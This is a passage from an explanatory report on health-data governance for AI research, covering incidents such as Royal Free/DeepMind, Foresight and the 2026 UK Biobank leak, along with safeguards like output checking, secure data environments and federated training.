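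The absence of known cases is weak evidence too, because someone who secretly looks up a neighbour has no reason to report it. If each such case had a one in ten chance of being discovered, ten cases would all stay hidden about 35% of the time. UK Biobank learned that its data had been put up for sale in April 2026 only because of an anonymous tip, so its own monitoring can't have been reliable at finding misuse.

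UK Biobank's oversight committee accepts that there is "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on re-identification. Its report is somewhat inconsistent. The opening letter assures participants that researchers receive no indirectly identifiable information, but a later section calls for an analysis of the re-identification risk from rare diseases and remote postcodes. The committee wants to commission outside research with other data holders that takes the latest AI models into account.

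Re-identification researchers could ask participants for permission, which would avoid the usual choice between easy targets and unethical ones. Testers would try to re-identify 1,000 randomly chosen volunteers using only what a stranger could look up, then try again with what a colleague might know. If they identified none of the 1,000, the true rate for that kind of attacker would probably be below 0.3%. Volunteers may differ from other patients, but the result would be much closer to an ordinary patient's risk than results from people who had already published their names.

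## Cases of records used without proper permission

Re-identification experiments measure what an attacker could do with patient records. Real cases of improper use are evidence of what has actually happened, and someone has usually investigated them. People discussing these cases use "harm" to mean three different things. An organisation may break the law, for example by passing on records without a valid legal basis. Patients may lose confidentiality, meaning that someone with no right to their records gets them. Patients may also suffer an injury, such as losing a job, paying more for insurance or becoming seriously distressed. One kind of harm can occur without another, as when a hospital breaks the law without injuring anyone or a legal transfer exposes private details.

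### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs hospitals in north London, agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. They wanted to develop Streams, a phone app that warns doctors and nurses when blood tests show signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to the test results and used no machine learning.

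The transfers began that November and covered about 1.6 million people. The records were identifiable, went back five years and included much more than blood tests. In April 2016, New Scientist revealed the details of the agreement and reported that the data would show which patients had HIV, had taken an overdose or had had an abortion.

The hospital said it was sharing the records for direct care. Doctors may pass a patient's details to others who are helping to treat that patient, because the law assumes the patient would agree. Because the hospital classed the sharing as direct care, the project did not go to a research ethics committee or the Confidentiality Advisory Group. The hospital had a reasonable argument for including so many people, since anyone might arrive with failing kidneys and the app needs earlier test results to detect a change. But until clinicians started using Streams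 on the wards in early 2017, DeepMind was using the records to test the app. Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, told the hospital that testing was not direct care and that patients would not reasonably have expected it.

The Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, agreed in July 2017 that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act. The Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that:

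- the hospital had not told patients enough about the use of their records, and had no proper legal basis for the testing;
- it had shared far more records than the testing justified;
- patients who didn't know about the transfer had no real chance to object;
- its contract did too little to limit what DeepMind received and did with the data.

The ICO ruled against the hospital, which was legally responsible for the records, and not against DeepMind. It didn't fine the hospital but made it promise to establish a legal basis for future tests, complete a privacy assessment and pay for an independent audit. Doctors kept using Streams, and auditors from the law firm Linklaters concluded in 2018 that the current use was lawful.

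The legal breach is clear, and patients also lost confidentiality because their identifiable records reached a company that had no valid basis for testing an app on them. However, nobody has shown that a patient was injured, and the ICO did not report that DeepMind's staff had looked up individuals, that anyone had stolen the records or that Google had used them for advertising.

The case is good evidence that how a project is labelled matters. If the hospital had called the work testing, it would probably have had to explain to the Confidentiality Advisory Group why it needed 1.6 million identifiable records, and the group might well have asked it to start with far fewer. But the project never had an ethics review, so the case offers little evidence about how long such reviews should take or how thorough they should be.

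### The claim for compensation

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. He brought the claim as a representative action, which in England lets one person sue for a whole group without asking each member to sign up. An award of £100 per patient would have totalled £160 million.

Everyone in the group must have the "same interest" in the claim, so a judge can't consider what happened to a patient whose records revealed an abortion when most of the other patients' records contained nothing similar. The claim has to succeed for the member with the weakest case, who might have gone to hospital once with a minor complaint and told friends all about it. The High Court decided in May 2023 that such a person had no realistic prospect of winning more than trivial damages, and threw out the claim.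 The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024.

Neither court decided that the transfer was lawful or that no patient had a good claim. A patient with a particularly sensitive record could in principle have sued alone. But few people would risk the legal costs for a modest award, so the failure of the group claim left most patients without a practical way to get compensation. The outcome is weak evidence about harm because the form of the claim prevented the courts from considering the circumstances of the patients most likely to have been harmed.

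### Foresight

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records covered November 2018 to December 2023 and contained more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses, hospital admissions and vaccinations. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the team used Llama 2, a language model that Meta lets anyone download.

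Some of the records came from GP practices, which had supplied them for COVID-19 research. After the researchers announced the project in May 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) objected. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the two bodies said they hadn't known anyone was using this data to train an AI model. They asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England paused the project in June while its data protection officer carried out a review.

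NHS England and the researchers had a substantial defence. The data and the trained model had stayed inside NHS England's secure data environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data, the model or its results. Members of the public had helped to approve and shape the research. *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that NHS England also said the work came under a data sharing agreement that a group representing GPs had reviewed, and that NHS staff checked any results before they left the environment.

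The most detailed criticism comes from medConfidential, a campaign group that wants patients to have more control over their records. Its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), argues that the GPs' group never reviewed Foresight itself. The minutes it cites show that the group discussed the wider research programme in June 2020 and July 2021, but work on Foresight began in 2023. If so, NHS England's statement and the GPs' complaint could both be true, because GP representatives would have reviewed an agreement covering many projects without being asked about this one.

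medConfidential says that a board run by Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity whose heart-disease data centre coordinated the programme, approved individual projects instead. The board took about a month on average. This resembles the pandemic arrangement that Williams and colleagues described. Such a system saves time, but it depends on the board to notice when a project goes beyond what the original reviewers had in mind, and a board that belongs to the research programme has less reason to object.

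It is debatable whether Foresight went beyond it. NHS England describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", and lists uses beyond COVID-19 research as something for the future. The pandemic affected almost every kind of illness, so a model of the whole population's health could plausibly help researchers study its effects. But the public announcement, as medConfidential quotes it, gave heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses as examples of what the model might predict. A GP who had agreed to supply records for research on a new virus might not have expected them to be used to build a general-purpose prediction model three years later.

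Some evidence suggests that the board had been too lenient. According to medConfidential, NHS England took away the board's power to approve new projects in June 2025 and sent the pending ones to its own Advisory Group for Data, which declined to support most of them. The group's published minutes (Advisory Group for Data, 2025) confirm that HDR UK's application came to its meeting on 12 June. But an advisory group can withhold support because an application is incomplete, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that patients had been at risk.

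medConfidential's complaint needs careful reading in other places too. It describes the pandemic dataset as the entire coded GP history of every patient who had not opted out. But the national GP data that Williams and colleagues used, apparently the same dataset, lacked many mental health diagnoses. The group is on firmer ground when it says that the records were still personal data. The ICO's guidance treats pseudonymised records that way, and medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. The dates of the births would probably single her out, and would then lead to everything else in her record.

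Approved researchers working in a monitored system have little reason to look for a particular patient. It matters more whether the model memorised any patients' histories, because the team hoped to use it more widely. According to medConfidential, the team had not worked out how to show that the model hadn't done so. One way to find out would be to compare patients in the training data with patients outside it, as Stibbe and colleagues did, but a model trained on almost everyone in England leaves few patients for that comparison.

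Patients had limited ways to refuse. ZME Science reports that people who had opted out of sharing their GP records were excluded, but that opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries.

The project's benefits are as uncertain as its risks. Members of the project published a preprint in August 2026, but medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the preprint contains no results from the model, because the team had not asked NHS England to check any for release before the pause. The lack of results is embarrassing because ministers had praised the project as a breakthrough. It is also mildly reassuring about privacy, since it suggests that no model output had left the secure environment through the official route.

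No regulator has published a finding. NHS England officials gave the Advisory Group for Data (2025) a spoken update in a confidential session that August. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that in September 2025 the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when responding to a request for it. medConfidential wrote in 2026 that NHS England's investigation report did not seem to be public. It is therefore unknown whether anyone broke the law, and there is no evidence that an outsider saw patients' records or that a patient was injured.

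The project had been paused for about 14 months by the time of the preprint, if medConfidential is right that nobody had submitted it for fresh approval by then. If a proper review by the GPs' group and NHS England's advisers had taken six months and ended in approval, doing it at the start would have saved about eight months. Even medConfidential accepts that researchers could have done the work safely under the agreed procedures.

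### Weill Cornell and uploads to AI tools

On 5 November 2026 Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, announced that people working on radiology research had entered patients' information into AI tools without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). The data came from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital and an associated imaging service. It included diagnoses, treatment plans, past procedures, medical record numbers, the dates and times of scans, and the names of the doctors or other staff involved. It did not include patients' names, addresses, phone numbers or financial details.

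The uploads took place between 10 and 20 June, according to *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report. Weill Cornell discovered them on 6 September, 78 days after the last one. It told the public 60 days later, the longest that American health privacy law allows a hospital to wait before notifying patients of a breach.

Weill Cornell admits that its staff broke its policies, but no regulator has yet said whether they broke the law. The loss of confidentiality is hard to judge because neither report names the tools or gives the number of patients involved. A tool running on the hospital's own computers would be much less worrying than a public chatbot. Weill Cornell found no sign that unauthorised people had seen or misused the information, and nobody has shown that a patient was harmed. Weill Cornell suspended the research, gave staff more training and asked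 for the data to be deleted. Copies may remain, however, and the exact time of a scan could help someone who knew the patient recognise the record.

Neither report mentions whether an IRB had approved the research. A similar case in California suggests that approval might not have prevented the uploads, since a board reviews the plan for protecting data but isn't present when researchers handle it. In May 2026, someone working on an IRB-approved study at Loma Linda University Health accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform. The file may have contained dates of birth, medical record numbers and some details of orthopaedic care, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool* (2026).

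Such uploads also happen outside research. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins warned 3,182 patients that a worker had put their data into an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). At a psychiatric facility run by Washington State, an employee used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing patients' names, diagnoses and medicines. The state notified the families of 12 patients, and a similar incident at a state hospital affected four more.

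These employees were probably trying to save time. Longer ethics review would not have stopped any of them, and it could make matters worse if researchers became impatient and turned to unapproved tools. Hospitals could do more by providing an approved AI tool that is as convenient as a public one, and by blocking uploads of patient files to any other AI tool.

### Google's American partners

Two American cases involved large transfers of patient records to Google that may have been legal. The University of Chicago's hospital gave Google several years of records for research on predicting deaths, long hospital stays and readmissions. The hospital removed names but left the dates of treatment and the doctors' notes, from which it had tried to remove identifying details. Because the records included dates, they did not qualify for HIPAA's safe harbor for de-identified data, so the hospital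 needed a data use agreement, which banned Google from identifying patients. The researchers reported that IRBs had approved the study or declared it exempt, without requiring patients' consent.

Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued Google and the University of Chicago in 2019. He argued that Google could identify patients by matching dates in their records with location data from their phones, and that the hospital had broken its promise to keep records confidential. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a federal appeals court dismissed the case in July 2023 because he had not shown a concrete injury. The complaint didn't allege that Google had tried to identify anyone, so the court considered the danger speculative.

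Dinerstein's suggestion was technically plausible, since few companies have more data on where people go. But a company that can identify patients may never do so, especially when a contract forbids it and discovery would cause a scandal. As in Prismall's case, the judges did not decide whether the transfer had been proper. A patient who was secretly identified would have trouble suing under this rule, because they would first need to find out about it.

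In November 2019 The Wall Street Journal revealed that Ascension, a Catholic hospital group, was moving the records of tens of millions of patients in 21 states to Google's systems. The records were fully identifiable, with names and dates of birth, and some Google employees could see them. Google and Ascension wanted to build software that would suggest treatments and help doctors search records. They had not told patients or most of the doctors.

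American privacy law generally allows a hospital to give identifiable records to a contractor that works on its behalf. The contractor must protect the records and may not use them for its own purposes. Because Ascension and Google treated their work as hospital operations, it also didn't need approval from an IRB. The federal health department's civil rights office opened an inquiry but does not appear to have announced any violation. Nobody has shown that Google misused the records or that a patient was injured.

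The main problem with the Ascension project was that the public learned about it from a newspaper. More than 100 Google employees reportedly had access to the records of people who did not know Google was involved. An earlier announcement would have taken little time, and patients could at least have asked what Google was allowed to do.

### I-MED and Harrison.ai

I-MED, Australia's largest radiology company, supplied scans and the radiologists' reports on them to Annalise.ai, which it had set up with the AI firm Harrison.ai. Annalise.ai used them to train software that finds abnormalities in scans. In September 2024, the news site Crikey revealed that I-MED had not asked patients for consent. Australia's privacy regulator started preliminary inquiries and later accepted the transfer.

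The regulator closed them in August 2025. Between 2020 and 2022, I-MED had shared fewer than 30 million imaging studies, each of which could include several images from one appointment. Before sharing them, it used software to remove text that could identify a patient, replaced identification numbers with codes, shifted dates at random and put some details into broad groups. The contract banned Annalise.ai from trying to identify anyone. The regulator was satisfied that the shared data no longer counted as personal information, so I-MED hadn't needed patients' consent.

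I-MED admitted that personal information had remained in the data in a very small number of cases. At this scale, even an error rate of one in a million would affect up to 30 studies. The regulator did not treat these errors as a reason to reject the whole process, which seems sensible, because requiring perfection would rule out almost any large dataset of scans.

The decision is useful to other AI teams because it describes what a regulator found good enough. However, the regulator relied on documents and explanations from the company and did not hire anyone to try to re-identify patients. It also ruled only on what the law required, and some patients might still object to a company training a commercial product on their scans without telling them. I-MED could have put a notice in its waiting rooms at little expense.

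### Which checks failed

None of these cases has produced evidence that a patient was injured. They differ much more in their legal outcome and in who got the records:

| Case | Check that failed or was missing | Official finding | Who got the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free and DeepMind | The hospital labelled testing as direct care, so no outside body reviewed it | The hospital broke data protection law | DeepMind, with patients identifiable |
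| Foresight | GP representatives had reviewed the programme but apparently not this project | None published | Approved researchers inside a secure data environment |
| Weill Cornell | Staff ignored the privacy policy, and nothing stopped the uploads | None yet; Weill Cornell admits a breach of policy | Unnamed AI tools, without patients' names |
| Dinerstein | No failure established | Case dismissed for lack of injury | Google, without names but with dates |
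| Google and Ascension | Patients weren't told, though the law didn't require it | Inquiry opened; no violation announced | Google, with patients identifiable |
| I-MED and Harrison.ai | De-identification missed a few details | De-identification accepted | Annalise.ai, almost all de-identified |

A slower ethics committee would not have fixed any of the failures in the table, because each needed a check at a specific point. The Royal Free project needed someone outside the hospital to question how it was labelled, Foresight needed a check on whether an earlier approval covered it, and Weill Cornell needed better control over what staff did with the data.

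### The limits of case reports

Cases come to light largely by chance. Journalists exposed the Royal Free, Ascension and I-MED transfers, and GPs learned of Foresight through its own publicity. Stories involving Google were also more newsworthy, so the list probably contains too many famous companies and too few obscure contractors. American hospitals must by law notify patients of many breaches, which may be why all the recent uploads to AI tools described here happened in the United States.

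Nobody knows how many AI projects have used patient records, so nobody can calculate the rate of controversies, either. Six would be 1% of 600 projects but only 0.01% of 60,000. In a survey that 葉 cites, 40% of hospital staff said they had seen colleagues use unapproved AI tools, and 20% admitted doing so themselves. This suggests that the reported uploads are a small part of the total, but staff may use an unapproved tool without giving it patients' records.

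The lack of proven injuries is also hard to interpret. An insurer that misused a leaked record would be unlikely to tell the patient, and the patient might never connect a higher premium with a research project years earlier. Patients may also lose trust and opt out after a controversy, even if their own records were safe. But lawyers and journalists examined the Royal Free and Ascension transfers for years and had good reason to look for an injured patient. Their failure to find one is modest evidence that serious injuries were uncommon.

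A systematic audit would be more informative than another scandal. medConfidential says it understood in 2025 that NHS England would audit every project that had used the pandemic GP data. If NHS England published the results, they would show what share of those projects had gone beyond their permission, including any that journalists and campaigners had missed.

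## UK Biobank in 2026: misuse after approval, and controls on data in use

In April 2026, sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, offered health data on UK Biobank's volunteers. In most of the earlier cases, someone had skipped a check or stretched an approval. In this case, the data was copied after the half a million volunteers had agreed to let researchers use it, an ethics committee had approved the database, and UK Biobank had approved the projects that the data came from.

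### How the data reached a marketplace

UK Biobank heard about the listings in an anonymous email, apparently from a researcher in China. Its staff then found more than 160 listings by about 100 sellers. According to the June 2026 report by UK Biobank's oversight committee, most sellers were offering either analysis help or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to be offering de-identified records of individual volunteers.

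Staff compared samples from the sellers with UK Biobank's files to find out which projects the data had come from. One listing led to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. Another led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee, also not registered on the project, had used a registered researcher's account.

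The remaining listing included a screenshot of volunteers' codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The project's leader contacted the seller and reviewed a dataset, but UK Biobank found that this dataset came from a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai. Nobody has explained how the Beijing codes got into the listing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April | UK Biobank receives the anonymous email |
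| 17 April | It notifies the privacy regulator |
| 20 April | It asks the government for help, and Alibaba starts removing the listings |
| 21 April | The full board hears about the incident |
| 23 April | A minister tells Parliament, and UK Biobank closes its research platform |
| 28 April | UK Biobank starts emailing volunteers |
| 7 May | It sends the last batch of letters to volunteers without a valid email address |

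The committee thought UK Biobank had taken too long to tell its board and volunteers about the incident. Many volunteers learned about it from the news, which upset them more than anything else about the response. By 22 May, 158 volunteers, about 0.04% of those UK Biobank could contact, had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

### What the committee could not verify

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, told MPs that the marketplace believed this too (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of volunteers' data from the Tongji listing, so someone else could have obtained a copy before the email arrived.

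The number of volunteers affected is also uncertain. The Xiangya listing advertised records on all 500,000, including diagnosis codes, but the seller's screenshots showed only some of the data.

The explanation for the two borrowed accounts comes from the hospitals, which had an obvious interest in blaming a junior person. UK Biobank couldn't check that explanation independently. UK Biobank has since received the platform's activity logs going back to mid-2024, but they may be incomplete. It doesn't know who, if anyone, the sellers were working with, or who stood to gain.

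Early official statements were more reassuring than the evidence justified. Murray told MPs that this was "a legitimate download of legitimate data by a legitimately accredited organisation". But the contract banned such downloads, and the hospitals themselves said that two of the people who made them weren't registered to use the data.

### The missing output check

Until 2024, UK Biobank gave most approved researchers a copy of the data they needed. It then stopped handing out new copies, with a few exceptions, and made researchers work on its online platform. By August 2024 it had marked all its own data files on the platform as non-downloadable.

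Researchers still had to take their results, such as the tables for a paper, off the platform, so it let them download files they had made. A user could copy volunteers' records into a new file, change it a little and download it as if it were a research result. UK Biobank believes that this is how the data left the platform in all three cases. Its rules forbade the practice, but nobody inspected the files.

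UK Biobank already knew about this weakness. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government not to put GP records on the platform until it could check what researchers took out. *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), published by the campaign group medConfidential a month before the listings came to light, described the platform as "seemingly without output checking". UK Biobank had decided that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it was buying an automated system. Meanwhile, the platform had neither manual nor automated checks for about 20 months.

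### What the ethics committee had approved

A research ethics committee in north-west England approved UK Biobank in April 2021, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026). The committee was due to review the approval in April 2026, the month of the incident, but UK Biobank requested and received a six-month extension. Under this approval, UK Biobank decides which projects may use the data, and researchers don't need a separate ethics review.

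UK Biobank staff check each applicant institution's research record, compare names with sanctions lists, and ask whether the research concerns health and is in the public interest. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford University, also reviews applications. This arrangement has saved researchers a lot of time, since more than 4,000 projects had received data by mid-2024.

A separate ethics review of each project would probably not have prevented the copying. A committee judging whether a hospital's research is worthwhile can't predict that a temporary employee will borrow someone's account two years later. Stricter rules about nationality would not reliably prevent misuse either. One MP wanted UK Biobank to exclude Chinese researchers, but it had previously suspended Yale University for misusing data.

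The committee that approved the whole database was in a better position to help, because it could have asked how files would leave the platform. But UK Biobank opened the platform to all researchers five months after the approval, and changed the download rules three years after that. A review every five years is too infrequent when the main safeguard can change completely between reviews.

UK Biobank's supervision relied heavily on trust. Each institution had to confirm once a year that it was following the contract and that everyone with access was registered. An institution that didn't know an account had been borrowed would have confirmed both in good faith.

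Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight should continue for as long as researchers have the data, and that institutions should answer for what happens to it. The argument is persuasive because the most useful evidence of misuse doesn't exist when a committee reads the application. A sudden export of hundreds of thousands of rows is much more informative than an applicant's promise not to export them. But continued oversight costs money, and it would slow research further if data holders kept every existing check as well. They could pay for some of it by spending less time on applications from teams that can't export records.

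### How the closure affected research

The government asked UK Biobank to close the platform until it could prevent such downloads. UK Biobank closed it on 23 April, stopping analyses that were still running, and told researchers to expect it back in early May.

That date soon proved unrealistic. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased reopening from September and extended every project by six months. At first, researchers would not be able to download any results. Staff would later check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. In April, Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* had reported that the automated system was due around the end of 2026. The oversight committee's report gives a more detailed schedule, in which developers finish the system's decision-making software between April and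 June 2027.

The platform didn't reopen in early September either. On 14 September a researcher asked on UK Biobank's forum whether users could at least continue their analyses without downloading anything. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for access: outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each project and institution had to be up to date with its training, reports and deletion of old data.

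On 22 October, Collins announced that a security company had cleared the platform. But Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and health data bodies. By then the platform had been closed for 204 days, about seven times the median length of a British ethics review in 2025, and the closure had outlasted the six-month extension. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December briefing on the "staged reopening", which suggests that access was at least close.

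UK Biobank stopped accepting applications for new projects and hoped to start again in late 2026. Its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next data release in the first half of 2027.

The closure hurt some researchers, who told UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines and conference submissions. Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that work had "ground to a halt". The total amount of research lost is harder to estimate. UK Biobank had received only 97 queries about the incident by 7 May, though researchers still had reason to hope for a quick reopening then. Many people could also work on something else, as Hunter argued about ethics delays.

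Even so, the closure may have taken up more working time than the check that UK Biobank had put off. Eighty staff checking files from August 2024 to April 2026 would have worked about 1,600 months in total. Murray said more than 16,000 researchers were using UK Biobank. If one in ten of them lost a month of work, the closure took up as much time as the manual checks would have.

This comparison leaves out the time researchers would have spent waiting for those checks. The missing check was also only one reason the closure lasted so long. The government chose to stop all access, and outside bodies then had to approve the reopening. If UK Biobank had been able to block every download at once, it would have had a much better case for letting people continue their analyses.

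### Copies that were already outside

The oversight committee made nine recommendations. The most important for preventing a repeat are to check everything that leaves the platform and to get rid of copies that researchers already have. The committee also wanted:

- a full review of how UK Biobank grants and supervises access;
- an outside review of its computer security;
- a dedicated security team;
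- independent research on re-identification;
- a fresh decision by the board on how much risk to accept;
- a way to alert the board within 24 hours;
- a way to contact every volunteer on the same day.

The old copies are a bigger problem than the three listings. UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 of them had not confirmed deleting their copies. In April 2026, around 1,200 unfinished projects still held downloaded data, which they must delete by April 2027. Some researchers have also accidentally put volunteers' data online when publishing their code.

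The committee wants to audit selected institutions, starting with those that pose the most risk. This should find some forgotten copies, but an institution can't prove that nobody kept another one. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* notes critics' long-standing warning that data holders have little control once data leaves its original environment. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Centre that it is already too late for data that has leaked online.

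### The Five Safes and the secure data environment

Many data holders organise their safeguards with a checklist called the *Five Safes*, which grew out of a model that Britain's statistics office published in 2003. It covers:

- *safe data*: whether the records still identify people;
- *safe projects*: whether the research is appropriate and in the public interest;
- *safe people*: whether the researchers are qualified and trustworthy;
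- *safe settings*: whether the place where they work prevents misuse;
- *safe outputs*: whether the results they take away could reveal anything about an individual.

An ethics or data access committee can assess the first three before the research starts. The other two need controls that work while researchers are using the data.

UK Biobank had followed the Five Safes since 2012, but it interpreted them loosely. For safe settings, it relied on a contract that required institutions to protect their copies of the data. For safe outputs, it reviewed researchers' publications, which would never catch someone who sold data without publishing. *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes a stronger version at Our Future Health, a similar British study that has an *airlock*, a checkpoint for files leaving its secure data environment. A committee therefore learns little from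 an applicant's statement that it follows the Five Safes unless it also asks how the applicant applies them.

A secure data environment that works properly stops approved researchers from taking a copy of the dataset and lets the data holder cut off everyone's access at once. But someone with a borrowed password can still look at the records. Requiring a second code at login makes a stolen password less useful, though it does little when a colleague shares the code too.

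The environment can save time, because nobody has to send out large files or set up a secure server at each university. It can also make some AI research impractical. Thomas said that models for analysing images can take months to develop and run, even on powerful graphics processors, and that this work isn't feasible on UK Biobank's platform. Imaging researchers raised such objections in 2024, and UK Biobank let some projects keep downloading data, though most of these exemptions were due to end in 2026. Better computers inside the environment would address part of the problem, but the data holder or the researchers would have to pay for them.

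The British government is moving towards such environments. In July 2026 it published guidance for the organisations it funds that hold human genetic data. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) says the guidance relies on secure data environments, controls on international access and the Five Safes. The guidance would have had only a limited effect on the Xianyu listings, because the data that UK Biobank traced were tables of health information, and UK Biobank had never let anyone download whole genome sequences.

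### Logs and output checks

A secure data environment can log who signs in, which records they open and what they download. Logging takes almost none of a researcher's time, helps investigators after misuse, and may deter people who know that someone reads the logs. UK Biobank's platform provider looked for suspicious activity, but only after it had happened. A better system would hold an unusually large download until someone had reviewed it.

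Misuse found in logs also needs to have consequences. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), a letter to Nature, calls for an international agreement combining real-time audits with legal accountability and sanctions. Such an agreement could take years, but data holders can already suspend a whole institution, which gives its managers a reason to stop people sharing accounts.

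Of these controls, output checking would most directly have blocked the Xianyu downloads. A person opening a file with 500,000 rows would immediately see that it wasn't a summary. Smaller disclosures take more skill to spot. Suppose one table shows that 49 patients at a clinic have HIV, and another shows that 48 of them are under 90. Anyone who knows the clinic's only patient aged 90 or over can then work out that this person has HIV. UK Biobank advises researchers to leave out very small numbers and to round others to a multiple of at least five. Rounding to the nearest five would turn both figures into 50 and hide the difference. But 48 and 47 would become 50 and 45, which would still reveal the diagnosis.

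Checking files by hand makes researchers wait, and they may have to request several more checks if a journal asks for new tables. Automated checks could reduce the wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker needs half an hour per file. Eighty people working seven hours a day could check 1,120 files daily. If software cleared the obviously harmless files and referred 2% to a person, about 22 would be left, which two people could check.

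The software would also make mistakes. If it missed 5% of files containing patients' records, someone who disguised the records in 20 different ways would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one file through. The data holder would therefore have to investigate the first blocked attempt instead of letting the user try again.

### Sending the code to the records

OpenSAFELY, a British system for analysing GP records, goes further by keeping researchers from seeing the records at all. Researchers write their analysis code using artificial patient records with the same layout as the real ones. OpenSAFELY then runs the code on the real records where they are already stored. Staff check the results before releasing them, and the system publishes a log of the code it has run.

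This removes the easiest ways to misuse the data. A person who borrows an account can't browse a neighbour's record or copy a table from the screen. They could still write code that disguises records as results, so OpenSAFELY also needs output checks, but that code would remain as evidence. Rocher told the Science Media Centre that such systems go further than UK Biobank's committee recommended.

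The disadvantage is that researchers can't look at a strange record to find out what went wrong. If the code finds 300 men recorded as pregnant, they have to work out why from summary tables and resubmit the code, and each attempt may add a delay. The approach suits a planned study of drug side effects better than an AI project whose developers need to look through thousands of scans and mistakes. However, a team can reuse working code, which saves time on later studies.

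*Federated training* applies a similar idea to AI models when several hospitals hold the records. A coordinator sends the same model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients and sends back the adjusted model. The coordinator combines the versions, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends the result back to the hospitals for another round of training.

For example, suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients, and after training they return values of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.90 for one of the model's internal numbers. The combined value is:

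*0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57*

The coordinator does this for every number in the model, often over many rounds. The patients' records never leave their hospitals, so there is no central copy to steal. But the values that hospitals send back can reveal something about their patients. Hospitals can reduce this risk by encrypting the values so that the coordinator learns only the total. An employee can still misuse the records at any one hospital.

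Federated training can avoid a long negotiation over moving records to another hospital, but every hospital has to approve the project, install the software and record its data in the same way. If each training round needs a reply from every hospital, it takes as long as the slowest one. Federated training would have been little help to UK Biobank, which already has its data in one place.

### Why a model is harder to check than a table

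A checker can understand what each number in a table means, and can remove a cell showing that three people in a village have a rare disease. A trained model may contain hundreds of millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular patient, so nobody can tell which ones to remove.

File size doesn't help a checker tell a model from a stolen dataset. A model with 100 million numbers, at four bytes each, takes up 400 megabytes, and so would 200 diagnosis or prescription codes for each of 500,000 people. Someone could therefore disguise a stolen dataset as a model, and a checker who opened the file would see a long list of numbers in either case.

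Staff could guard against this by running the training code themselves and releasing only the model they produced. They would also have to read the code, in case the author had written it to store records. Rerunning the training might take an afternoon for a small model, but repeating months of training would be very expensive.

A model can accidentally memorise patient data even when the team that trained it is honest. Passing the memorisation tests described earlier gives some reassurance, but only about the attacks that the staff tried. A later attacker may know more about a patient or have better tools.

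The data holder can instead keep the model inside the secure data environment, as NHS England did with Foresight, and check only its answers. This avoids releasing the model's weights and lets the data holder withdraw access if someone finds a new attack. But a hospital that wants to use the model for its own patients would have to send their records to the environment or install the model on its own computers, which would require releasing the weights.

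## Harm to patients from models built on their records

A model built from patient records can harm patients even if the hospital keeps every record secure. The model might overlook the sickest people, or raise so many false alarms that nurses stop responding. Output checks and access logs are meant to catch leaks, so they can't prevent this kind of harm. Two American examples are unusually well measured because researchers compared each model's predictions with what happened to thousands of patients.

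### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

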